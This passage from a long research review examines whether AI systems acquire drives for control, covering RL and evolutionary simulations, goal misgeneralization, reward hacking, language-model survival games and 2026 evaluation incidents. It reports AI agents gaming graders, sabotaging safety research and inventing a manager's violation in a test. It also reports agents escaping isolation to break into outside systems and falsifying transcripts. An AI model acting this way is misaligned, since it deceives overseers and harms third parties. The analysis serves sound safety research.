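- An action network chose where to move. If a move led to a situation that the first network rated more highly, the agent learned to make such moves more often.

The agents inherited their goals and learned how to achieve them. Ackley and Littman compared populations that both evolved and learned with populations that did only one of these, and measured how long each took to die out. Populations that did both lasted longest, those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. By this measure, evolving the goals helped only a little once agents could learn.

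In early generations, the genes for valuing nearby food stayed fairly constant, while those for the initial action network varied. Later the pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman's explanation is that agents were by then born approaching food, so they no longer needed the goal to learn the behaviour, and selection stopped preserving the goal, which then drifted.

### The value of a drink

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, looked for the goals that selection should favour, without simulating evolution. They tried thousands of reward functions, let agents learn with each one, and checked which produced the highest fitness.

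In one experiment, food lies in one corner of a six-by-six grid and water in another. An agent that eats is not hungry for one step, which adds one point to its fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a 10 per cent chance at each step.

Of 3,240 reward functions, the best one gave these rewards at each step:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
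|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The best reward function makes a drink almost as valuable as a meal, although drinking by itself does nothing for fitness. A hungry agent loses 0.04 fewer points per step if it isn't thirsty, and a drink lasts ten steps on average, so it saves about 0.4 points, ignoring the discount. A meal gains 0.51 points, since the agent gets 0.5 instead of −0.01.

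The alternative is to reward only eating and let the agent discover that water is useful, but this is slow. The food is at least five moves from the water, so an agent that goes straight there has at most a 59 per cent chance ($0.9^5$) of still being able to eat when it arrives. Many of its drinks therefore lead to no meal, which makes the connection hard to learn.

Too large a penalty for thirst also does harm. If an agent lost an extra 0.5 points for each step it was thirsty, a drink would prevent a loss of about five points, equal to the reward from ten meals, and the agent would have good reason to stay beside the water. In the experiment, only a narrow range of thirst penalties, with 0.04 the best, did better than ignoring thirst. Under some reward functions, agents were thirsty far less often but did not eat often enough.

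If the food were removed, drinking could no longer raise fitness, but a thirsty agent would still lose the extra 0.04 per step, so it should keep returning to the water. That would be a drive by the definition used so far, though a rather odd one. If the food came back and the agent could eat while thirsty, it would get 1.0 for doing so, compared with 0.5 for eating when not thirsty, and would have no reason to drink. Agents in the original world were rarely thirsty without also being hungry, so the search was under little pressure to find a sensible reward for that state.

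Singh and colleagues ran one experiment in which the useful activity brought no fitness for a long time. Agents lived for 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes, which contained food only in the second half. The best of the 54,000 reward functions searched rewarded opening a box even when the agent stayed hungry. Agents with this reward function learned to open the boxes while the boxes were still empty, so they were ready when food appeared. They opened boxes for 10,000 steps without gaining fitness because the act itself was rewarded. Over their whole lives, this behaviour increased their fitness, which is why the search chose that reward function.

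The 2010 paper adds a foraging experiment with a starker result. A simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors and can't see a worm until it reaches it. Each time it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. Singh and colleagues counted the worms eaten in 10,000 steps:

| What the bird is rewarded for | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 60.5 |
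| Eating, and doing what it hasn't done recently | 408.7 |

The simulated bird planned as if its current view contained everything relevant, so it usually got stuck when it was rewarded only for eating. The best reward function gave novelty almost seven times as much weight as eating, which kept the bird searching. A built-in drive can therefore make up for an agent's limitations, and a better planner might not need it. This is some evidence that a very capable AI would have less use for built-in drives than an animal does, though it would still have good reason to seek control as a means to other goals.

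These agents had no rivals, and their reward functions could depend only on things such as hunger, thirst, boxes and novelty. The experiments show how selection can turn a means into a goal, but unlike Leimar and Bshary's agents, these agents could not use control over others as a means.

### Keys without chests

Ordinary reinforcement learning may also turn a means into a goal, as selection can, because an agent learns to value things that predict reward. But these learned values are less durable. Singh and colleagues note that in animals a learned reward loses its power unless it is often paired with the inborn reward it predicts, whereas the appeal of exploring does not need such pairing. A software agent that keeps learning should likewise stop valuing a means that no longer leads to reward. But engineers often stop training an agent before they deploy it, and it then can't unlearn the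 values it has acquired.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what agents do when a means becomes abundant after training has ended. Their agent moved through mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while keys themselves earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

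*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses two versions of a maze containing keys and chests. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, every key opens a chest. An agent that seeks keys for their own sake will behave much the same as one that seeks only chests, so the two will earn nearly the same reward. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, seven of the keys are useless, and the two agents should behave quite differently.

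Langosco and colleagues trained their agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. When they moved it to mazes with many keys, it routinely went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. It found its way through mazes it had never seen, so it wasn't repeating a fixed series of movements, the way an orchard agent would be if it kept guarding where the gap used to be.

The researchers say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this behavior was easier to learn because keys gave more frequent feedback than chests. It also worked well in training, where keys were the bottleneck.

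The agent may have collected surplus keys for less interesting reasons than valuing them for their own sake. It sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the screen displayed in a corner. That looks more like attraction to pictures of keys than a goal of acquiring them. The agent also had no memory beyond the current image and little or no experience of keys that were no use. Detours may also have had little effect on its expected reward, since with the discount factor of 0.999 used in the study, delaying a chest by 50 steps reduces its value by only about 5 per cent. Average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but the paper doesn't report how many surplus keys the agent collected, so it is hard to tell how strong the tendency was.

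*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar pattern in a game where agents collect apples, avoid monsters and can pick up shields for protection. In the same test, agents trained under different conditions collected different numbers of shields and apples, so what they had learned to value depended on their training.

More varied training can prevent such mistakes. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent was trained to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran to the end anyway. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made this much less common. A means is therefore most likely to become a goal if it was useful in almost every case the agent saw in training.

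The agent that hoarded keys shows that something like a drive can develop without selection over generations. But the keys were tools in an otherwise empty maze, so hoarding them took nothing from anyone.

### Cheating that spreads

Language models provide evidence on a larger scale, but it is harder to interpret. During training, a program often grades a model's work, and the model may learn to get a high grade without doing the task properly. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write code might make the tests stop before they can fail. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, links the spread of such tricks from task to task to the kind of failure seen in the keys-and-chests example.

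In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in its own coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the misbehaviour included sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. The models had been rewarded only for passing coding tests.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports an attempt at the UK AI Security Institute to reproduce the result with openly available models. The models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The test most relevant to control casts the model as a trading assistant at a firm that will expand the AI's role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model can invent a violation.

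After training on documents about the cheats and then on the coding tasks, two runs of a small model misbehaved in 65 and 39 per cent of trials on this test, and two runs of a larger model in 25 and 15 per cent. Both models misbehaved significantly more often than when the researchers trained them in the same way but made cheating impossible. On the other tests, these four runs misbehaved at rates between 1.5 and 15 per cent. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a further follow-up from 2026, reports that models trained only with reinforcement learning exploited their rewards without becoming egregiously misaligned.

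Framing a colleague to gain influence looks like control-seeking, but it's less clear that control had become a goal. Jose and Stastny's experiment suggests another explanation. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, and misbehaviour rose only in the runs that learned to cheat. In some runs, they added an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this case. Those models also cheated, but scored about as well on the behaviour tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

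The instruction changed only what the cheating meant. If cheating had simply taught the model that seizing an advantage is rewarded, calling the cheating acceptable should have made little difference. The model seems to have learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be bad in other ways, so training it to cheat probably brought out those other traits too. This resembles Boudry's explanation of apparent self-preservation in language models.

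Such associations can be hard to remove. Jose and Stastny also trained the model beforehand on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking positively. Its answers then favoured cheating, even when challenged, yet it became more misaligned after learning to cheat than models without this earlier training. A model's statements about its values are evidently a poor guide to how further training will change those values.

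Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found a different pattern in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), when they trained a much larger model on 80 environments they knew to be open to cheating. In simulations, the trained model attacked other computer systems to obtain an answer key, which the version from before this training never did. But it appeared well behaved where there was no clear grader and misbehaviour would not have earned a high score. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or of seeking reward beyond the current task.

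This model sought control of other people's systems when that improved its score and otherwise seemed to leave them alone, as one would expect if control was only a means. If anything had become a goal in itself, it was the score. The evidence against a drive for control isn't conclusive, because the researchers also say that ordinary behaviour tests barely revealed that anything was wrong with the model, and such tests might miss a drive for control too.

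Even the model's apparent interest in its score is ambiguous. OpenAI points out that a model may value a grader's approval for its own sake, or may seek it to protect another aim, such as gaining influence later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training could also lead AI systems to want things closely related to reward, including being deployed. A model that wanted to be deployed regardless of what it was used for would be close to having a drive for influence. The experiments above don't show that training has produced such wants.

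### A direct test

Leibo and colleagues' apple-picking game, Gathering, offers a simple way to look for a drive in agents that can exclude others. Researchers could take an agent that had learned to tag rivals when apples were scarce, freeze its policy, move it to a world where apples are plentiful, and measure how often it still tags rivals.

With the invented numbers used earlier for Gathering, each tag in a world of plenty would leave the agent with five fewer apples and no benefit. To interpret the result, researchers would also need the same agent's tagging rate in scarcity and the rate among agents trained only in plenty.

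A high rate wouldn't be enough, since the agent might fire at anything that crosses its path. A map with a walled region would help, because the experimenter could then move the entrance. It would also help to let the agent start learning again. The main possibilities should look different:

| What the agent has | Frozen, with plenty of apples | Entrance moved | Learning resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
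| Control as a means | Stops excluding others | Ignores the entrance | Stays peaceful |
| A habit | Continues | Guards the old place | Gradually stops |
| A learned goal | Continues | Finds and guards the new entrance | Gradually stops |
| An inborn reward for exclusion | May continue | Finds and guards the new entrance | Continues |

Results for the last column may take a long time to appear because, as the hawk–dove equations showed, an agent that almost always attacks can be very slow to learn not to. Slow change therefore doesn't by itself show an inborn goal. The experimenter would have to make sure the agent sometimes tried leaving its rivals alone.

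What the agent saw in training also matters. If it never played plentiful games, it may keep tagging for the same reason that the maze agent kept collecting keys, but if it played them regularly, it could have learned to stop. The coin result suggests that even a little variety could make a large difference, so researchers should vary the share of plentiful games in training and find the share at which tagging disappears.

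Parts of this test already exist. The keys-and-chests experiment moved a frozen agent from scarcity to abundance, but there were no other agents to exclude. Hamon and colleagues varied the food supply for their evolved foragers, but those agents could not keep others away from it. A version with rivals, a defensible food supply and a penalty for guarding it would come much closer to testing what Zador and LeCun deny.

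## Language-model agents under scarcity and at work

Unlike the agents in Gathering, which began by moving at random, an agent built on a language model has already learned from a great deal of human writing, including many stories of hunger, rivalry and war. Researchers can describe a world to it in a few sentences, list the available actions and ask for its next move, with no further training. If the agent attacks a rival, the cause may be the payoffs, the wording of the description, or what the model has learned about people.

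### Two agents and nothing to eat

In Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, simple agents compete for food on a grid. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models into a similar world of 30 by 30 cells. They gave the agents no goal, only a description of the world and its rules:

| Action or event | Change in energy |
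|---|---|
| Stay in place | −1 |
| Send a message | −1 |
| Move one cell | −2 |
| Reproduce | −150 |
| Step onto an energy source | +50 |
| Kill a nearby agent | + the victim's energy |

Agents could also give each other energy, and an agent that ran out died. The designers therefore supplied the means of attack and a gain from using it, as Yaeger did in PolyWorld. They also used some suggestive language in the instructions, which included "attack and kill", and in the form agents filled in at each step, which asked for their "thoughts and feelings" and had an optional line for naming an agent to attack.

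In one experiment, which ran for 1,000 steps with the population capped at 60, only agents running GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked other agents. GPT-4o agents shared energy often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1 mini agents mostly tried to reproduce and shared little.

The experiment on extreme scarcity was much smaller. Two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each, and the world contained no food. An agent that stood still could last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it killed its neighbour at once. The researchers repeated this test after adding one sentence to the instructions: "You are a player in a simulation game." In a separate test, they told a single agent to fetch a treasure that lay beyond a poison zone and warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill it. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model behaved in the way described:

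| Model | Attacked | Shared energy | Attacked when told it was a game | Did the task despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83 |

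(For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's text has the effect of the game sentence the other way round.)

All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably six trials of each kind. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 8 per cent of the time. The other differences are even less certain.

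Masumori and Ikegami's own figures cast doubt on their conclusions that larger models are more aggressive and that the attacks are evidence of "genuine survival instincts". GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are among the larger models, and neither ever attacked. A general survival instinct should show up in both tests, but only GPT-4o strongly favoured its own survival in both. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the trials but crossed the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually gave energy away, but refused to cross the poison two times out of three.

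The poison test is also ambiguous. An agent that expects to die soon may turn back because it reasonably doubts that it can collect the treasure. The models that went ahead travelled about seven cells north on average, compared with 13 or 14 when the path was safe, possibly because the poison killed them on the way.

The comparison between plenty and scarcity is weak as well. The result fits the hawk–dove game's prediction that animals fight more when they can't eat elsewhere, but the two experiments also differed in length, in the number of agents and in whether agents could find food at all. A better test would vary only the food supply, across several levels.

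### Survival pressure and reproductive pressure

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied the pressure on agents in steps. The title refers to a 1908 psychological law that performance is best at a medium level of stress. Sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gathered food and tokens on a nine-by-nine grid. Each used up a fixed amount of food per turn, called upkeep, and died if it had none left. Attacking used up a token and injured the victim. By Pasichnyk's description, the attacker took nothing from its victim, so the main benefit of attacking was having one fewer competitor.

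| Upkeep | Attacks | Trades | Survivors | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 76 | 11 | 3 | 60 |
| 2 (second run) | 85 | 12 | 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 63 | 12 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 61 | 29 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 39 | 16 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 19 | 8 | 1 | 20 |

Pasichnyk's main finding is that trade was most common at medium pressure, but this depends on a single run at upkeep 5. Agents attacked fewer times as food became scarcer, mainly because they died sooner. Attacks made up roughly 12 or 13 per cent of all actions at the lowest upkeep and 9 per cent at the highest, so these agents fought about as readily in mild scarcity as in severe.

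Food was short even in the mildest setting. The eight food sites grew 24 units per turn, while 16 agents needed 32. That was enough to feed 12 agents indefinitely, yet only three or four survived. The agents may have fought far more than was necessary given the shortage, although some may simply have failed to find food.

Pasichnyk then ran one game in which agents competed to reproduce. Eight "providers" could propose to eight "choosers", who accepted or refused. Upkeep was 2, as in the two runs with the most attacks, but no agent attacked another. Agents tried to reproduce 17 times and had three offspring, and 12 of the 19 agents were alive at the end.

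Pasichnyk suggests that agents avoided attacking potential mates. That would fit the idea that aggression disappears when it brings no benefit. Reproduction also used up tokens, so agents had another reason not to use them on attacks. But this was a single game, and it also had a smaller grid, fewer turns, a newer version of the software and a new option to send messages, any of which could have affected the result. Words such as "reproduce" may also have suggested a different kind of story than a fight for food does.

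Other studies confirm that behavior depends heavily on the model. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), agents could share resources fairly, cooperate, or exploit resources in ways that harmed humans. Some models hardly ever chose harmful exploitation, while others chose it up to 36 times in one simulation, even when resources were abundant.

More recent models have shown little tendency to harm rivals when they gain nothing by it. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. The researchers told the agents that survival was their main aim, so the study tests how agents pursue survival, not whether they value it unprompted. An agent used energy for every word it generated and earned energy by answering exam questions, called jobs. If it ran out, it shut down until another agent donated some.

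In one version, an agent could spend 10 units of energy to sabotage a job so that nobody earned anything from it. Only one model, Qwen3-8B, did this, four times across five runs, and only when instructed to maximise its own energy. The other models had little reason to, because sabotage brought the saboteur no energy. In Masumori and Ikegami's world, by contrast, an agent that killed a rival gained whatever energy the rival had left.

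The competitive instructions did have subtler effects. Agents more often recommended the same job to several others, who had to split the reward if they succeeded. They never donated in the standard version of the competitive game. When Hansen and colleagues changed a sentence in the instructions to tell agents to maximise the group's total energy, one model used 29 per cent of its actions to make donations, mostly to revive larger models that wasted energy, and it sometimes shut down as a result. In a separate experiment, Hansen and colleagues halved the number of jobs, but they didn't also give agents the option of sabotage.

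### Cooperation across generations

Human writing contains a great deal about fairness and reputation as well as rivalry. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied whether groups of agents would become generous. In each round, one agent in a pair could give away some of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. The same two agents never met again, so a donor could gain only if others rewarded its reputation. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the 12 agents survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

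Donations and wealth grew in three of five runs with groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents. They did not grow reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and they shrank slightly with GPT-4o. In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave away at least half of their resources on average, while in the other two they gave 44 and 47 per cent. Small differences at the start may therefore determine whether a group ends up generous or selfish.

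The researchers also tried a version with punishment, in which a donor could spend some of its resources to destroy twice as much of its partner's. Gemini's agents did so in 14 per cent of encounters and left their groups much poorer. Claude's did so in 0.06 per cent and tended to end up richer than before. This is some of the clearest evidence that agents will harm each other to their collective disadvantage. It doesn't necessarily mean they seek to harm others for its own sake, because survival depended on being richer than others, and the agents were told that they could punish and warned that others might.

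It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. When a new agent rewrites a survivor's strategy, the language model may make it slightly more generous each time, regardless of which strategies succeed. Vallinder and Hughes noticed signs of this in Claude. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show how to check for this kind of drift. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly rewrite the instructions of agents that did arithmetic, and included a condition that replaced agents at random. Accuracy in that condition still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With ten runs, the rise could have been luck, but a study without the random condition might have attributed it to selection.

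Newer models have kept much of the cooperative tendency. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, using three prompt styles for each model. A simulation then started with four agents of each type and kept copying successful ones until only one type remained. The cooperative type won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style, and the neutral type narrowly led in the other two.

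Aggression took over in 5 per cent of simulations on average when the prompts named the game and used its technical vocabulary. When Zúñiga Bolívar disguised the game as an everyday situation, such as a trade negotiation, this rose to 15 per cent, still well below the third expected by chance. The models' training data presumably covered the prisoner's dilemma and the success of cooperative strategies in it, and the models may have made less use of that knowledge when they didn't recognise the game. Some of the cooperation and some of the aggression seen in experiments may therefore be repeated from training data.

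These populations had only 12 members. Willis and colleagues, whose simulated users copied successful neighbours, found that selfishness dominated in large groups in all three games they studied. The two results may differ because of group size or how strategies spread.

Agents can also overuse a resource without being greedy. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a lake of fish, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. In the fishing version, each agent decides privately how much to catch every month, and then the agents talk. If they take too much, the fish disappear for good, so even a purely selfish agent should hold back if it cares about future catches. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) suggests that agents may not hold back because they can't predict the long-term consequences of their actions. Researchers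 can test this by adding a sentence that tells agents how much the group can take before the stock starts to shrink. If that sentence alone makes them hold back, poor foresight rather than greed caused the overuse.

### An inheritance at second hand

Masumori and Ikegami think their agents' behaviour comes from training on human writing. Evolution shaped how people think about danger, food and rivals, so a model that learns to predict what people write may also learn to put survival first. Pasichnyk suggests something similar and calls the training data a kind of "genetic memory".

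If they are right, natural selection gave people the wish to dominate, and machines learned it from books and websites. Zador and LeCun could then be right about where the wish comes from but wrong to find this reassuring, because a machine could learn it from people without having evolved itself.

But the attacks may have a less dramatic explanation, close to Boudry's account of language models. A description of two starving strangers, one of whom can kill the other, resembles the opening of many stories, and a model trained to continue text may continue it in a familiar way. One attacker's message fits this explanation well: "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings." If this is right, the model has learned how such characters behave, and it would behave quite differently if the opening resembled another kind of story.

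The sentence about a game was meant to help decide between these explanations. GPT-4o attacked less when the prompt included it, and Masumori and Ikegami argue that this is because the model had previously treated the threat as real. They may be right, but a change of story would have the same effect, so the result doesn't favour either explanation. The researchers also replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and found similar behaviour. However, all three versions still describe a fight, and agents that run out of energy still "die".

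Human writing can't be the whole explanation. All eight models learned from a great deal of it, probably including much of the same text, but five never attacked in the scarcity test. Developers then train their models further in different ways, partly to make them helpful and harmless, and this later training is a likely source of the differences in behavior. Zúñiga Bolívar likewise found that which company made a model was a better predictor of the outcome than the model's generation.

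*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language models with human participants in repeated games on networks, and found that the models matched people at the group level but not as individuals. A simulated society's resemblance to a human one is therefore weak evidence that the same motives drive both.

Better controls could separate the explanations, starting with truly neutral wording. Researchers could call energy "credits", say that a session closes when its credits run out, and replace attacking with "merge", which closes another session and collects its credits. This would keep the payoffs the same but remove most of the story. If attacks disappeared, the story was probably their main cause.

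Researchers could also make the opposite change, which would be just as useful. They could keep the starving strangers and the word "kill" but make a killed agent's energy vanish, and tell the agents so. An agent that kills only to get energy should then stop. An agent that is acting out a desperate fight might continue, and so might one with a drive to eliminate rivals, so this test also needs a neutral version to distinguish the two.

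A third control could show whether agents value survival for its own sake. In the poison test, researchers could tell agents that the task is complete once they touch the treasure, whatever happens afterwards, and place the treasure close enough to reach. An agent that turned back would then be giving up the task to survive. To check whether the word "die" is what makes agents turn back, other agents could face blue squares that end the session after a few moves.

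The most direct test would be to train two models from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on text without stories of survival and rivalry. This would be expensive, and it is hard to say what human writing would be left without those stories.

### Lessons from research on apes

The problem of reading human motives into behaviour is older than language models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

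Those earlier researchers reported remarkable feats, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, but when he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see four similar weaknesses in research on scheming:

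- It relies on striking anecdotes.
- It often lacks control conditions.
- It has no clear theory of what would count as scheming.
- It describes results in terms of what models "want" or "know" when simpler explanations are available.

They suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless scenario. Suppose a model is told to finish some work and also to let itself be shut down, and it sometimes ignores the shutdown instruction. Researchers might then tell a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If it wavers in the same way, the first result may reflect confusion about conflicting instructions more than a wish to survive. They also compare a language model to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't reveal how he or she behaves off stage.

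Much of the criticism in their paper also applies to simulated worlds, although the paper isn't about them. Masumori and Ikegami quote vivid messages from attackers, draw large conclusions from what were probably six trials per model, and speak of instincts. They also describe reproduction as a sign of "intrinsic reproductive drives", although an agent choosing at random from the list of actions would also reproduce whenever it had enough energy. But they did report how often each behaviour occurred, vary the wording and include a safe path to the treasure, which is more than many anecdotes offer.

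Summerfield and colleagues anticipate several objections. They accept the first, that AI gets much cleverer from year to year and apes don't. The second is that models sometimes write out their plans to deceive. Summerfield and colleagues answer that this written reasoning may reflect only part of what determines a model's behaviour. The third is that a model able to scheme is dangerous whether or not it is inclined to. They agree that there is some risk, but consider it a different kind because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do.

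The third answer depends on models being compliant. The actor comparison also has a limit that matters more as agents get real tools, because an agent playing a burglar can commit a real burglary if it has internet access. Whether it has a burglar's motives is important for predicting what it will do next, but the victim is harmed about as much either way.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Nobody had scripted the break-in, so the complaint about contrived scenarios has less force here. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, communicated on an unauthorised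 message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given one of these. They soon worked out how to produce the proof without doing the task. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

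LeCun is therefore only half right that the agents were doing exactly what they had been asked to do. They were trying to score well on their assigned task, but METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside the task. Qi, Wright and colleagues deliberately produced similar reward hacking, in which a model attacked other systems to raise its score.

The agents also organised themselves. One became a coordinator, sent hundreds of assignments and wrote that the agents should build a way to delegate and "not own everything". In a sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Nobody had specified this arrangement, which gave one agent a good deal of influence over others. But the agents were dividing up work on a shared problem, so this wasn't a dominance relationship. The risks some agents took don't look much like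 a struggle for rank either. They ran experiments that could have made them fail their own task, to gain information for the group, though others who ran such experiments believed they had already spoiled their chances.

The evidence about motives has limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, covered about a week of activity and relied heavily on AI systems to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. The conclusions also rest partly on the agents' written reasoning, and Summerfield and colleagues urge caution about such reasoning. Still, the agents' actions fit the same explanation, since most of their messages before the attack were about ways to deceive or tamper with the scoring.

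Anthropic's models caused similar incidents for a different reason. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company's first automated search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed that case. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others of the kind.

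In these tests, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. That September, Anthropic nevertheless judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of those it evaluated.

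Both companies' agents gained control of other people's computers without being told to attack those particular targets. This is control-seeking in the sense used for the simulated agents, and they apparently did it to complete a task or get a high score. The tests had assigned the agents hacking tasks, so it isn't surprising that they used hacking to do this.

The attack on Hugging Face was probably unnecessary. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer never checked how agents had obtained their proof, so the agents could have submitted the proof they already had. A false belief explains why they sought control that brought them no benefit. Without that explanation, the behavior could be a sign of a drive for control. To test for such a drive, researchers would have to convince such agents that their scores were safe, leave the opportunity for access open, and see whether they still took it.

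## The dispute over natural selection acting on AI systems

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to protect their scores, and nothing suggests that natural selection had inclined them to do so. But companies and users copy some AI systems and drop others, and a few researchers think this is enough for evolution to begin. If they are right, Zador and LeCun's reassurance that AI never went through natural selection applies only to past systems.

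### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

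None of the three conditions requires genes, and Hendrycks thinks AI development easily meets them all. Systems will vary because customers want them for different tasks. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse designs and data, or train one system to imitate another. Some systems attract more users and imitators than others. Hendrycks compares this to the history of web browsers, in which Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built Internet Explorer's replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

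Hendrycks concludes that competition between companies and between militaries will favour "selfish" AI, meaning systems that tend to spread their own information, often at the expense of others, regardless of intent. An AI that automates a job and puts someone out of work can count as selfish. This definition is much broader than control-seeking, and Hendrycks says in an appendix that selfishness need not involve seeking power. An agent that hoards power may leave fewer descendants than one that gives some up to create offspring.

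Hendrycks still expects control-seeking to spread, for practical reasons. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. A system entangled in a customer's daily operations is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to survive and become the basis for the next version. He also sees safety eroding in the history of chess programs. People could inspect the rules of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, is far stronger but much harder to understand.

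People do the selecting in all these cases, but Hendrycks argues that competition leaves them little choice. A developer who removes a profitable but dangerous trait may lose to one who keeps it. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that Hendrycks offered verbal arguments where a formal model would have been useful. Such a model would have to settle whether AI systems that are hard to remove spread faster than developers withdraw them. Suppose that one system in ten is hard to remove, and that such systems therefore leave 20 per cent more copies than the rest in each round of copying. After ten rounds, they make up 41 per cent of all systems. If developers detect and withdraw 30 per cent of them before each round, they make up only about 2 per cent after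 ten rounds. Their share stays constant if developers detect and withdraw one in six.

Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so selection takes place, but the traits it favours depend on what people look for and how often they find it.

### Boudry and Friederich on domestication

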